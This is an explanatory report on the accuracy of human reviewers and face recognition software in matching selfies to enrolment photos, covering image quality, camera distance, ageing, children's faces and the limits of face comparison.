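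White and colleagues suggest that the officers they studied did not learn from experience because they rarely found out when they were wrong. An officer who accepts a good impostor normally hears nothing about it, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour may find out later.

### Good reviewers, bad reviewers and how well they know it

Individual accuracy varies widely around these averages. Some of the Sydney officers got everything right on a test, but a significant proportion scored below 70%. In Megreya and Burton's study, students tried to match a live target to an array of ten faces. When the target was missing from the array, the best students wrongly picked somebody on 5% of trials and the worst on 72%. A driver's chances of a correct decision therefore depend heavily on which reviewer handles the case.

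A reviewer who is good at recognising honest drivers isn't necessarily good at catching impostors. Fysh and Bindemann found that students who did well on one set of match pairs also tended to do well on another (a correlation of 0.68), but tended to do slightly worse than others on mismatch pairs (−0.28 and −0.25). We would expect roughly this pattern if many of the differences between people were in their thresholds, as with Anna and Ben. An employer that measures only how often reviewers wrongly reject genuine users could reward those who approve nearly everybody.

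Fysh reports that some people's accuracy changed by up to 20% when they matched the same faces on consecutive days, while others were perfect every time. A single short test can therefore overstate a reviewer's usual accuracy if they take it on a good day.

Reviewers may not know when they are likely to be wrong. Carragher and Hancock note that people are only moderately good at judging their own ability, and everyday life gives them little chance to improve. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if we meet a stranger twice and fail to recognise him, we assume we have met two people, and nothing corrects us. White and colleagues suspect that passport officers may not realise the task is difficult, because recognising people they know is so easy. They did not ask the officers how confident they were, so this remains a guess.

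In Fysh and Bindemann's study, students who had correctly judged a mismatch pair rated its similarity at 2.97 out of 7 on average, while those who had mistaken the pair for the same person rated it at 3.93. The students who were fooled apparently saw more resemblance. They gave their ratings after making their decisions, so they may partly have been justifying their answers. But if the resemblance seemed real to them, the error would not have felt like a guess. Telling reviewers to refer any case they feel unsure about to someone else would then miss some of their worst mistakes.

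### Faces of other ethnic groups

Experiments support the Federation of American Scientists' point that people are better at matching faces of their own race. In one that Fysh reviews, British viewers made 14% more errors with Egyptian faces than with British ones. Egyptian viewers had more trouble with the British faces, so a harder set of photos can't explain the difference. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 83% with faces of the viewers' own group to 72% with those of another, which means about two-thirds more errors.

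When a company sends selfies to reviewers in another part of the world, two drivers with equally good photos could face quite different risks of losing their accounts, depending on whether the reviewer grew up among faces like theirs.

Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of people. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (2025) uses the sorting task outside the Western populations that psychologists usually study, and reports that people who do well at it also tend to do well on standard face tests. If that holds up, the difficulty of recognising one stranger across several photos is not limited to British students.

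The photo collection behind the Glasgow test consists mostly, and perhaps entirely, of young, light-skinned people, according to *You shall not pass* (2020). Even if a reviewer scored perfectly on the test, a company would still know little about how well that person matches photos of older or darker-skinned drivers. To find out, it would need test pairs showing people who resemble its customers.

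## What image quality, lighting and camera position take away

The Glasgow test, like most face matching tests, uses sharp, evenly lit photos of people who face the camera. A driver's selfie may be dim or tilted, with the phone 30 centimetres from his face. *About Face* (Favelle, Hill and Claes, 2017) cites measurements in which a change of lighting altered the image of a face more than a change of viewpoint did, and both altered it more than a change of identity. A reviewer who goes by how alike two photos look, as people mostly do with strangers, is therefore partly comparing lighting and camera position.

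### Resolution, compression and blur

Each pixel records one brightness and colour, averaged over everything it covers. If a face is 15 cm wide and spans 20 pixels, each pixel covers 7.5 mm, so a small mole or the crease of an eyelid blends into the surrounding skin. If the face spans only 8 pixels, each one covers almost 2 cm. *Forensic Facial Comparison* (Bacci, Davimes and colleagues, 2021) cites European standards that set a minimum of one pixel per millimetre, or 150 pixels across the same face.

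*The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching* (Bindemann, Attard and colleagues, 2013) measured how low resolution affects viewers' ability to match faces. Twenty students judged 160 pairs from the Glasgow photo collection with no time limit. In most pairs, the researchers reduced one face to 20, 14 or 8 pixels across and left the other sharp. The d' and c values in the table come from the average rates, so they are approximate.

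| Width of the poorer image | Match pairs judged correctly | Mismatch pairs judged correctly | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (up to 350 pixels) | 90% | 85% | 2.3 | −0.12 |
| 20 pixels | 66% | about 60% | 0.7 | −0.08 |
| 8 pixels | 48% | about 60% | 0.2 | 0.15 |

At 20 pixels, the students wrongly accepted about 40% of the mismatch pairs, up from 15%, and wrongly rejected a third of the match pairs. At 14 pixels, they did no better than guessing on match pairs. Familiarity also helps at low resolution. Bindemann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people still identified about half of a set of famous faces at 10 pixels across.

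The students lost much of their ability to tell faces apart, but their response bias (c) hardly moved, so they did not become clearly stricter or more lenient. Trinh, Dunn and White (2022), in *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, found the same pattern with 91 students. Pixelating one photo of each pair lowered sensitivity but did not detectably shift response bias. If professional reviewers behave like this, a company can't count on them to become more cautious as the pictures get worse.

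Compression can do similar damage to an image with plenty of pixels. Software shrinks the file by discarding fine variation within small blocks, so a picture 1,000 pixels wide may contain much less detail than its size suggests. Blur from a moving hand or head spreads each point of the face over its neighbours. The pixelation experiments don't show how much compression or blur hinders a reviewer, though *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* notes that people seem to cope better with distortion in still images than in video.

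### Light and shadow

In a greyscale image, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Underexposure pushes the pixel values of a face towards 0, and overexposure pushes them towards 255. If two neighbouring points both end up at 0, or both at 255, the difference between them is lost, and Bacci and colleagues warn in their 2021 review that editing may not recover it. Harsh light also creates edges where the skin has none, which a reviewer could mistake for the line of a cheekbone. Skin tone is also an unreliable guide. In the group's own comparisons of photographs with CCTV, it looked different even between two images of the same man.

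Favelle and colleagues tested the effect of light direction with computer-generated faces, which let them keep everything else the same. Students saw a face from the front, lit from the front, for a second and a half, then chose which of two new pictures showed that face. Light from 45 degrees to the left or right made no reliable difference to accuracy, but light from 45 degrees above or below reduced it when the face pointed straight ahead. The researchers suggest that symmetry may matter, because viewers can roughly infer the shaded half of a face from the lit half when light comes from the side, but can infer much less when it comes from above or below.

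The faces in this experiment had no hair or ears and shared the same average skin, so real photographs would give viewers more information. Still, the result suggests that a driver under a bright ceiling lamp may be harder to match than one beside a window.

*Incongruence in Lighting Impairs Face Identification* examined the effect of overall brightness. Participants learned faces from bright or dim photographs, then tried to recognise them in photographs of the same or different brightness. Switching between bright and dim made identification worse. This was a memory test, so the change may affect a reviewer less when both pictures are on the screen.

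### Head angle, expression and coverings

A turned head hides one cheek and shows the nose from the side. In an experiment by Favelle and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89% for front views to about 80% for faces turned 45 degrees to either side, so the error rate nearly doubled.

Surveillance cameras usually add a vertical angle. A camera 1.5 m above a person's eyes and 3 m away horizontally looks down at an angle of

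arctan(1.5 / 3) ≈ 27 degrees

People also tend to tilt their heads down by 15 to 20 degrees as they walk, which brings the total angle above 40 degrees. The recommended limit for comparing faces is 15 degrees, according to the 2021 review. A driver who holds the phone in his lap is photographed from below instead, so the image shows his nostrils and the underside of his chin.

Expression changes the shape of the face itself. A smile widens the mouth, lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. *Camera-to-subject distance affects face configuration and perceived identity* (Noyes and Jenkins, 2017) lists expression among the changes that earlier studies found to reduce accuracy with strangers' faces. Passport rules prevent most of this by requiring a neutral expression, but a selfie app may not enforce one.

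Caps and sunglasses hide parts of the face that a reviewer would otherwise compare. Bacci's group had analysts compare ordinary photographs with CCTV images of men wearing caps or sunglasses. The analysts' chance-corrected accuracy, where 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect, was 82.6% with bareheaded men and 68.1% with men in peaked caps. The camera was high up and the sun was strong, so the peak and its shadow left little more than the ears and part of the lower face visible.

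The score was higher with sunglasses (90.4%) than without. It seems unlikely that covering the eyes helps. The sunglasses test involved only a few dozen men, who may have been easier to tell apart. The researchers suggest instead that analysts who work through a fixed list of features have to look at the ears and the outline of the head, where sunglasses hide very little.

### How a close camera changes a face

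A phone held close to the face makes the nose look large and the ears look small. People often blame the wide-angle lens, but the distance is what matters. In a simple camera, the width of an object in the image is

image width = f × W / D

where W is the object's real width, D is its distance from the camera, and f depends on the lens. The tip of the nose is nearer to the camera than the ears are, so it has a smaller D and the camera enlarges it more. If the ears are a distance d behind the tip of the nose, the nose is enlarged relative to the ears by a factor of

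(D + d) / D

The lens term f cancels out, so a wide-angle lens causes the effect only indirectly, because the user has to bring the phone close to fill the frame. Cropping or resizing the picture afterwards doesn't undo the effect, as *Focal Length Affects Depicted Shape and Perception of Facial Images* also points out.

Suppose the ears are 12 cm behind the tip of the nose. With the camera 0.32 m from the nose, perspective enlarges the nose relative to the ears by a factor of 0.44/0.32 = 1.375. At 2.70 m, the factor is 2.82/2.70 = 1.044. So the nose looks about 32% larger, relative to the ears, in the close photo than in the distant one (1.375/1.044 = 1.32).

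| Distance from camera to nose | Enlargement of the nose relative to the ears |
|---|---|
| 0.32 m | 38% |
| 0.50 m | 24% |
| 0.80 m | 15% |
| 1.50 m | 8% |
| 2.70 m | 4% |

Most of the distortion caused by a close camera is gone at a distance of one metre, so holding the phone slightly farther away noticeably reduces it in a selfie.

Noyes and Jenkins tested the two distances in the worked example. They photographed 18 students with an iPhone at 0.32 m and at 2.70 m, in two sessions a week apart, and scaled all the faces so that the eyes were equally far apart. Another 23 students, who didn't know the people in the photos, saw each pair of photos for five seconds. They recognised 97% of match pairs when both photos were taken from the same distance, but only 69% when the distances differed. Accuracy on mismatch pairs was slightly higher when the distances differed, at 92% compared with 84%.

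When the two photos were taken from different distances, viewers became less able to tell faces apart (sensitivity, d', fell from about 2.9 to 1.9) and much more inclined to see two different people (response bias, c, moved from −0.46 to +0.45). Pixelation had mostly reduced their ability to tell faces apart. An honest driver with a close selfie and an enrolment photo taken from across a room would therefore face a high risk of rejection. That risk should be much smaller if the enrolment photo is also a selfie. The difference in distance would not help an impostor.

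A second group of 22 students had studied alongside the people in the photos for over two years, and they were more than 96% correct in every condition. They recognised their classmates even though the spacing of the features had changed, so measuring the distances between features is a poor way to identify anyone. Noyes and Jenkins measured five such distances. The ones between nose and mouth changed with the camera's position, while those between eye and nose did not. If a reviewer measures distances on the screen, the result may therefore depend on how far from their face the driver held the camera.

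The review screen could make matches even harder to recognise by showing both faces at the same size. In another experiment, Noyes and Jenkins showed viewers the close photo large and the distant photo small, with perspective lines between them, and viewers recognised 78% of match pairs. When the sizes were reversed, they recognised 70%. People apparently correct for distance when they can see it. US and Australian passport guidance set a minimum camera distance of about 1.2 m but no maximum, and the researchers would like standards to specify both.

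Photos taken from very close may also make a worse impression. In *Perspective Distortion from Interpersonal Distance Is an Implicit Visual Cue*, Bryan, Perona and Adolphs (2012) found that people rated faces photographed this way as less trustworthy and less competent, and invested less money with the people shown in a trust game. We don't know whether this influences a reviewer looking for fraud, but it would be an unfair reason to doubt a driver.

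### Four kinds of image, 400 comparisons

In practice these defects occur together, and the pooled results in *Prioritising quality* (Bacci, Briers and Steyn, 2024) show how much they can matter in combination. Analysts had used a standard list of facial features to make 400 comparisons, each between one target image and ten good-quality candidate photos. In some sets, none of the candidates was the man in the target image.

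The target images came from ordinary photographs, digital CCTV at eye level, standard digital CCTV mounted about 3 m up, and old analogue CCTV.

| Target image | Comparisons | Correct identification | Correct "no match" | False positive | False negative | Too poor to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 75 | 92.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Eye-level CCTV | 95 | 91.6% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
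| Standard CCTV | 100 | 71.0% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Analogue CCTV | 130 | 20.8% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 7.7% |

Adding the two kinds of correct answer, analysts were right in 98.7% of the comparisons with photographs and 25.4% of those with analogue CCTV.

The standard and eye-level images came from the same model of 4-megapixel camera. In the standard position, the camera looked down at 27 degrees and the face filled 0.46% of the picture, or roughly 18,000 pixels. At eye level, the camera was 0.8 m from the face, which filled 14.4% of the picture, or roughly 576,000 pixels. False positives dropped from 21% in the standard position to 1% at eye level.

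Middling and very bad images led to opposite errors. With standard CCTV, analysts picked out a candidate 92 times and were wrong 21 times, nearly a quarter of the time. With analogue CCTV, they picked one out only 29 times and were wrong twice, but missed the true match 85 times. This may be because a middling image shows enough of a face to suggest a resemblance but too little to rule it out, while a very bad image shows too little to suggest anyone.

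Low resolution alone probably doesn't account for the false positives, because the students in Bindemann's and Trinh's pixelation experiments did not become noticeably readier to say "match" when one image was pixelated. The steep angle and deep shadows of standard CCTV may have contributed, and so may the task, since an analyst with ten candidates may be tempted to choose the closest. A reviewer with one selfie and one enrolment photo doesn't have that choice, so the 21% is not an error rate for selfie checks.

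The effect of darkness is also hard to separate from that of camera position. False positives were more common with underexposed faces, and Bacci and colleagues advise analysts who compare darker-skinned faces to prefer an overexposed image to an underexposed one. But 21 of the 24 false positives came from standard CCTV, which was also by far the darkest source. On average, 32% of the pixels in those faces were nearly black, compared with 4% to 8% for the other sources. Any other problem with that camera's position would show the same association with false positives. The paper also contradicts itself about overexposure, linking it to more false positives in the results and to fewer in the discussion.

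The study's database contained only Black South African men aged 18 to 35. This is a welcome addition to research that usually uses European faces, but the findings may not carry over to women or older people. The researchers reanalysed old comparisons, so they couldn't vary one defect at a time. They also noticed motion blur, uneven light and faces that merged with the background, but did not measure how much these impaired the comparisons.

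The error rate also depends on how errors are counted. In its 2021 review, the same group described the false positive rate for photographs and standard CCTV as low, at under 1.6%. That figure apparently treats each of the ten candidates as a separate comparison, so one wrong choice is averaged with nine correct rejections. Investigators receive a wrong name from one image in five, and they would be unlikely to consider that rate low.

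### Which features remain usable

Bacci and colleagues adapted a six-level scale for deciding whether an image is worth comparing. It uses 15 facial components, such as the ears and nose, from a list by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for face examiners. A component counts as usable if an analyst can describe it even superficially.

| Level | Components unusable, of 15 | What an analyst can still describe |
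|---|---|---|
| 1, optimal | None | Small features, skin texture and fine hair, all in detail |
| 2, good | At most 1 | The same features, with some details unclear |
| 3, satisfactory | 2 to 4 | Small features, but no longer the structure of the skin |
| 4, sufficient | 5 to 9 | Small features barely or not at all |
| 5, poor | 10 to 12 | Only large features, such as the overall shape of the nose, ears and head |
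| 6, insufficient | More than 12 | Too little for a comparison |

At level 3 or worse, a missing freckle or fine scar is not evidence that two images show different people, because the image could not have shown the mark. At level 5, the analyst can compare only shapes that many people share.

The scale is easy to apply, and two people who scored the same 16 images agreed almost perfectly. Levels 1 and 2 were mostly associated with correct answers and level 6 with wrong ones, while levels 3 to 5 predicted little either way. Using only the level, a statistical model correctly predicted whether the analysts had been right in 67 of 78 test cases, compared with 55 for predicting "right" every time. Part of the improvement may reflect camera type, because all 130 analogue images were at level 6.

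Bacci and colleagues also recommend that the face, head and neck should fill at least 6% of the picture. This is doubtful as a general rule because the number of pixels in that share depends on the image's resolution. In an 18-megapixel photograph, 6% is over a million pixels, while in a 4-megapixel frame it is 240,000. Faces on standard and analogue CCTV filled almost the same share of the picture, 0.46% and 0.41%, yet the results were very different. Most of the study's images were also either well above 6% or below 1%, so it can't show where between those ranges the limit should be. The researchers want more tests there.

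### What enhancement can and cannot restore

Sharpening increases the contrast at edges already in the image, including false ones from compression or pixel blocks. AI upscaling adds new pixels based on the many faces in its training data. The result can look like a much better photograph, but it can't restore identifying details that the camera never recorded.

Suppose two neighbouring points on one man's face have brightness 100 and 140. A low-resolution camera merges them into one pixel with the average value, 120. On another man's face the same points are 60 and 180, which also average 120. Nobody can tell from the 120 alone which pair produced it. If two men's faces produce the same low-resolution image, any enhancement will give the same picture for both, including any clear eyelid or smooth cheek it adds.

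An upscaled image may be worse for a reviewer than the blurred original, which at least looks unreliable. The upscaled image could look like level 2 while holding only the information of level 6, and the reviewer might reject an honest driver because the software left out a mole.

Some kinds of processing help because they make better use of what the camera recorded. When Bindemann and colleagues shrank pixelated pairs to a quarter of their original size, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points for match pairs and 12 for mismatch pairs. Shrinking the picture makes the distracting edges of the pixel blocks less visible. Reducing it to an eighth brought no further gain. Reviewers could easily try this by zooming out, though people tend to zoom in on an unclear picture.

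Combining several images can add information, since each may contain something the others lack. Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing CCTV*, found that averaging several pixelated images of the same person made up for the accuracy human viewers had lost through pixelation. Averaging sharp images made no difference. The method requires certainty that all the images show the same person, which is easier to establish with frames from a single short video than with selfies from different days.

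Brightening a dark picture can reveal differences that were recorded but are too faint to see, except in areas where every pixel is already at 0. Bacci and colleagues doubt that many courts would accept images altered in this way. There seems to be no point in degrading the good photograph to match the poor image. In *Face Recognition Is Robust With Incongruent Image Resolution*, Liu and Seetzen compared poor video with a sharp photo and with a degraded one, and matching was occasionally better with the sharp photo.

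### The same defects and the software

Poor images also make faces harder for algorithms to recognise. Ritchie and colleagues tested a simple recognition method and a commercial app, both now a decade old, and found that pixelation reduced their accuracy and averaging improved it.

NIST's October 2026 results are a better guide to current software. The best algorithm wrongly rejected about twelve times as many same-person pairs with unattended kiosk photos as with supervised border photos. Tilt, cropping and other defects vary together at a kiosk, so the gap doesn't show how much each one contributes.

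The leading software is still far more accurate than people. In the best kiosk result, it rejected 3.34% of match pairs and accepted one mismatch pair in 100,000. That corresponds to a d' of about 6.1, against 2.6 for the Sydney passport officers. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because the officers faced impostors chosen for their resemblance, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

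Poor photos mostly make the software reject genuine users, whereas pixelation made human viewers more likely both to reject true matches and to accept false ones. If the software rejects a driver because his selfie is dark and tilted, a reviewer who sees only that selfie and the enrolment photo lacks the same detail and is usually less able to make up for it. A new photo, taken in even light with the phone at arm's length, would probably help an honest driver more than human review of the old one, although it would also give an impostor another attempt.

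## What the years between two photographs change

Most of the matching tests described so far used photos taken minutes or days apart, whereas an enrolment photo may be years old. Passports and driving licences are valid for ten years in most countries, according to *Matching face images taken on the same day or months apart* (Megreya, Sandford and Burton, 2013). A company that never asks for a new profile photo may use the same one for even longer. With adults, a gap of a year or two makes viewers reject many more genuine pairs but hardly changes how often they accept a pair that shows two different people. Children's faces change so much that viewers make more of both errors.

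### What changes in an adult face and what lasts

Some changes take only days or weeks. A haircut, a beard or a suntan can change how someone looks in a photo more than several years of ageing. Weight gain rounds the cheeks and blurs the jawline, and illness can hollow the face. Lost teeth or new dentures change how the lips sit and how long the lower face looks. Surgery can reshape the nose, the eyelids or the jaw.

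Over ten years, slower changes add up. The skin loses elasticity, so lines deepen and eyelids droop. Hair thins or turns grey, the tip of the nose tends to sink, and the earlobes lengthen. Photographs of someone at 25 and 35 may differ mainly in weight and hair, while skin changes probably account for more of the difference between 55 and 65.

The bones of an adult skull change much less than hair does, so the forehead, eye sockets and cheekbones keep roughly the same shape. The folds of the outer ear and most scars and moles also last. A reviewer with an old enrolment photo should compare these features rather than the hair, though they can be hard to see in a poor image.

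### What seventeen months did to accuracy

Megreya, Sandford and Burton photographed 56 young Egyptian men twice, an average of 17 months apart. The two cameras, lighting, pose and neutral expression were the same both times, and all the men were clean-shaven. The differences between the sessions therefore came almost entirely from the men themselves.

In one experiment, 80 Egyptian students judged pairs of these photos. In the other, 80 different students looked for a target among ten faces, and the target was missing half the time. Neither group had a time limit. The table shows results averaged across the two sessions.

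| Task and answer | Same-day photos | Photos months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Match pairs accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Mismatch pairs rejected | 86% | 86% |
| Ten faces, target present: target chosen | 79% | 58.6% |
| Ten faces, target present: "not there" | 11.3% | 27.7% |
| Ten faces, target present: wrong face chosen | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| Ten faces, target absent: "not there" | 67.5% | 64% |

With pairs, the students wrongly rejected three times as many genuine matches when the photos were months apart, but they caught impostors just as often. The small drop in the last row could be due to chance. When the target was among the ten faces, most of the lost identifications became "not there" answers, but about a fifth became a wrong choice. An old photo of the right man can therefore lead a police investigator with a list of candidates to choose someone else.

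Calculated from the average rates for pairs, sensitivity (d') fell from 2.35 for same-day photos to 1.61 for the others, and response bias (c) rose from −0.10 to 0.29. The students may have kept the same standard, even though a rise in c suggests a stricter one. The value of c depends on where the viewer's cutoff lies relative to the midpoint between the average match pair and the average mismatch pair. On a similarity scale with the average mismatch pair at 0, the cutoff was nearly the same for same-day photos (1.07) and the others (1.10). The average match pair fell from 2.35 to 1.61, so more match pairs were below the cutoff.

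Part of the loss in accuracy seems to come quickly, from ordinary differences between one day and another, so it probably doesn't continue at 20 percentage points every 17 months. Megreya and colleagues cite an earlier study by Davis and Valentine, who found more errors even when the images were only a week old. Davis and Valentine also warned some viewers that the video they were matching was a year old, but the warning generally didn't make them more accurate. Printing the date of the enrolment photo on the review screen may therefore do little good by itself.

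The result has held up with new viewers. Megreya and Latzman (2020) gave students in Qatar the same kind of matching test in *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*, a study mainly of whether people who suppress their emotions are worse with faces. They report that acceptance of match pairs fell from 91.2% for same-day photos to 76.7% for photos taken months apart. The figures in the tables for their two experiments average slightly lower, at 90.8% and 75.9%.

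This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the new viewers saw the same faces: the photos taken months apart came from the 2013 collection. Megreya and Latzman also give the average gap as roughly seven months, while the original paper reports 17.2 months with a standard deviation of 7.3. They may have used a subset of the photos, or somebody may have copied the wrong number. The two papers are therefore not evidence that accuracy falls more slowly over seven months than over seventeen.

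### Older photos at the Sydney passport office

Two years after their live test of passport officers, White and colleagues asked the 34 students who had posed as applicants for a new picture, taken with a phone or webcam, and a scan of their current passport or driving licence. Twenty-one replied. Twenty-seven officers and 38 other students then compared each new picture with either a two-year-old photo from the experiment or the official ID photo, whose age the researchers didn't know.

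Officers and students together judged 70.9% of the match pairs and 89.4% of the mismatch pairs correctly. That gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.35, so they leaned towards answering "different people", whereas the officers in the live test had leaned towards accepting. The official ID photos were harder to match than the two-year-old ones, mostly because the students did badly with them. The officers, who took much longer over each pair, did about equally well with both.

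The rejected match pairs can't be attributed entirely to the two-year gap, because the new pictures came from phones and webcams and the old ones from a video camera. Noyes and Jenkins found that a change in camera distance alone can make viewers reject a third of genuine pairs. The Egyptian experiment isolates the effect of time better, but the Sydney one is closer to a driver's situation because it compares a selfie with an older picture from another camera.

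Other tests have also found errors in matching photos from real identity documents. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching With Driving Licence and Passport Photographs*, people tried to pair 30 new photos with the current UK driving licence photos of the same group, and made 19 wrong pairings on average. The task exaggerates the error rate somewhat, because each wrong pairing uses up a photo that belongs to somebody else.

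### Why old photos mostly hurt genuine users

White and colleagues suggest that the results are lopsided because an ID photo looks less like its owner as the years pass, but no more like anyone else. An impostor had no connection with the photo to begin with, so ageing is about as likely to make him look less like it as more. If 1,000 honest users had photos like those in the Egyptian study, viewers would wrongly reject about 100 of them if the photos were taken the same day, and about 300 if they were taken 17 months earlier.

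A company that receives complaints from those 300 people might tell its reviewers to be more lenient with old photos. Honest users would be accepted again, but the looser threshold would also make old photos easier for impostors to exploit. With a d' of 1.61, viewers who went back to accepting 90% of match pairs would also accept about 37% of mismatch pairs, up from 14%.

An impostor could also deliberately choose an old document, hoping the reviewer will attribute every difference to the years since the photo was taken. The experiments with adults don't test this, because no one chose their mismatch pairs to exploit the age of a photo.

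### Children's faces

A child's skull is still growing, so even the bone structure that helps with an old photo of an adult is unreliable. Yet Canada, the UK, the US and Australia issue children's passports that are valid for five years. Kramer, Mulgrew and Reynolds (2018), in *Unfamiliar face matching with photographs of infants and children*, tested how useful such photos are for identifying a child.

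Thirty Canadian students compared pairs of photos of babies under a year old. Photos of the same baby were taken at most a few weeks apart, but the students were right only 72% of the time. Another 30 students compared a baby's photo with a photo of a child aged four or five, and were right 64% of the time. This second group wrongly rejected 36% of the pairs that showed the same child and wrongly accepted 35% of the pairs that showed different children.

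The mismatch pairs were easier than those in real fraud, because the researchers had paired the children at random, sometimes a boy with a girl. In two further experiments, they kept only the pairs that had caused the most errors and tested 212 people online. These viewers scored about 56% with two baby photos and 52% with a baby and an older child, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same people scored 70% to 73% on the short Glasgow test, which also consists of difficult pairs. The exact percentages wouldn't apply at a border, because Kramer and colleagues picked some of the hard mismatch pairs because of a single earlier wrong answer, and the photos of older children came from celebrity news.

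Professionals do better, though they make a different mistake. Michalski, Heyer and Semmler (2019), in *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, gave 120 staff at a government agency 198 pairs of photos each, 23,760 pairs in all, from the agency's own files. The younger photo showed a child aged from birth to 17, and the two photos were taken zero to ten years apart. For the mismatched pairs, the researchers used face recognition software to find lookalikes in the files, much as a careful fraudster might look for a similar child.

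The staff were right on 87% of match pairs and 77% of mismatch pairs. Both kinds of pair were harder to judge when the children were younger. A longer gap between the photographs made no reliable difference to accuracy on match pairs but lowered it on mismatch pairs, noticeably beyond seven years. In the worst combination of age and gap, the staff recognised only 45% of mismatch pairs as different children, although the figure for each combination rests on just 60 judgements.

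This is the opposite of the adult pattern, probably because people expect a child to change and so forgive differences that would make them reject a pair of adult photos. They keep accepting genuine children but also accept more strangers, as a lenient company would with its adult users. Michalski and colleagues point out that the consequences are worse with children. A family whose passport renewal is wrongly held up can send more photos, but a wrong acceptance could let someone take a kidnapped child abroad.

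Software also performs poorly on the youngest faces. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) tested four published face recognition models on young children followed for two years. With the threshold set to accept one mismatch pair in 1,000, the best model accepted 47.55% of match pairs at the first follow-up, and results got worse as the gap between photographs grew. These are research models, so the leading commercial algorithms may do better, but a model that rejects more than half of match pairs leaves many cases for human reviewers.

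### How software copes with ageing adults

A gap of several years between photos of an adult reduces software's accuracy much less than it reduces people's. Deb (2017) analysed photos of 18,007 people, with an average of eight photos each over 8.5 years. Two commercial algorithms could verify 99% of these people while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 pairs of photos of different people. One did so for gaps of up to 10.5 years and the other for gaps of up to 8.5 years. Accuracy dropped significantly after 8.5 years. Even these algorithms, now nine years old, could handle a gap several times longer than the one that lowered the Egyptian students' accuracy by 20 percentage points.

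Ageing still matters. NIST reported in 2019 that the best search algorithms missed only about one person in 1,000 when the portraits were good, and it attributed the remaining errors largely to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor images. NIST's 2021 one-to-many report added a table showing how misses increase with the time between two photos. By 2023 NIST was ranking algorithms separately on border photos at least ten years apart and mugshots at least twelve years apart, and different developers led the two rankings, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

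*Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) found that similarity scores declined gradually over time for every algorithm it tested, but by very different amounts. Scores varied more among photos taken on the same day than from one day to another. A genuine user whose score has fallen close to the threshold over the years may therefore be rejected because of lighting or a pose that would not have mattered a few years earlier. A cautious extrapolation in the study suggests that scores could eventually fall below the threshold, especially with weaker algorithms.

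When the software wrongly rejects a user whose enrolment photo is old, a reviewer who sees the same photo is unlikely to correct the error. The same is true when the selfie is dark or tilted.

### When to take a new enrolment photo

The obvious remedy is to take a new photo. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025), which measures how stored face data change over a decade, also discusses periodic re-enrolment. MSUToday (2017) reported on a Michigan State University study of 23,600 repeat offenders' mugshots and included the advice that civil systems renewing photos less than once every four years should consider a shorter interval. That advice concerns software, but for human reviewers the experiments suggest a shorter interval, perhaps a year or less, though nobody seems to have tested which interval works best.

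Renewal has its own weak point, because somebody must check that the new photo shows the same person as the old one. When a ten-year passport is renewed, the photos are about ten years apart, and the reviewer often has to compare them without seeing the applicant in person. More frequent renewals shorten the gap and make each comparison easier.

It would be safer for a company that collects selfies every week to keep the original enrolment photo, add recent selfies beside it, and replace the original only after a fresh check of an identity document. If the company instead replaced the enrolment photo with the latest selfie it accepted, a lookalike who passed once would have his face become the reference, and from then on the system might accept him and reject the account's owner. Keeping several photos would also make the result depend less on one picture. Megreya and colleagues describe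 a test in which viewers looked for the same man among 30 faces using three different ID photos of him, and found him 67%, 58% or 46% of the time, depending on the photo.

A reviewer would have a poor basis for a decision about a baby even if enrolment photos were renewed very often, because the Canadian students were wrong more than a quarter of the time with photos taken weeks apart at most.

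## What two images cannot show, whoever compares them

When a driver's selfie matches his enrolment photo, the company lets him start work. That decision depends on four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. The two faces look alike.
2. Both images show the same person.
3. That person was in front of the camera when the app asked for the selfie.
4. The person in the enrolment photo is the rightful holder of the name on the account.

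A reviewer can see whether the faces look alike and can infer from that, with plenty of errors, whether they belong to one person. The comparison has no bearing on the other two claims, that the driver was in front of the camera and that the account is in his real name. If the camera filmed a good photograph of the driver, both images show him, and even a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve the pair. If a man opened the account with his own face and a stolen name, the same reviewer would approve every selfie he took. An image may contain other clues, such as the edge of a screen, but looking for those is a separate task from comparing faces, and people who are good at one aren't always good at the other.

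### Twins and lookalikes

How strongly a match supports identity depends on who else could be in the picture. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(match if same person) / P(match if somebody else)

Suppose the account holder passes the software's threshold 99% of the time and a random stranger passes it one time in a million. A match is then 990,000 times as likely from the account holder as from a stranger, so it is strong evidence against a stranger. But if the other person is an identical twin who passes 90% of the time (an invented figure), a match is only 1.1 times as likely from the account holder. A company that thought either twin equally likely to be holding the phone would be 50% sure it was the account holder before the check and 52% sure after a match.

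Lookalikes are harder to tell apart than strangers but easier than twins. The supermarket cashiers were nearly twice as likely to accept a card with a lookalike's photo as one with a different-looking person's. An account renter can pick out a close lookalike, as can someone searching a database.

Marks on the skin can help distinguish two similar faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on manipulated passport photos, Ngan and Grother (2025) recommend comparing scars, moles, tattoos and ears, but warn that a scar may be newer than the older photo and that make-up can hide a mole. Fingerprints and irises are better evidence because they differ even between identical twins, and some countries store them on the passport. A selfie app usually has neither, so it would have to rely on something like a password, which brothers may share.

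### Copies, recordings and false camera feeds

In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera something other than their own live face, such as a printed photo, a recording on a tablet or a mask. In an injection attack, they feed false images into the system behind the camera. Comparing faces does not protect against a copy of the right face, because a more faithful copy gets a higher similarity score.

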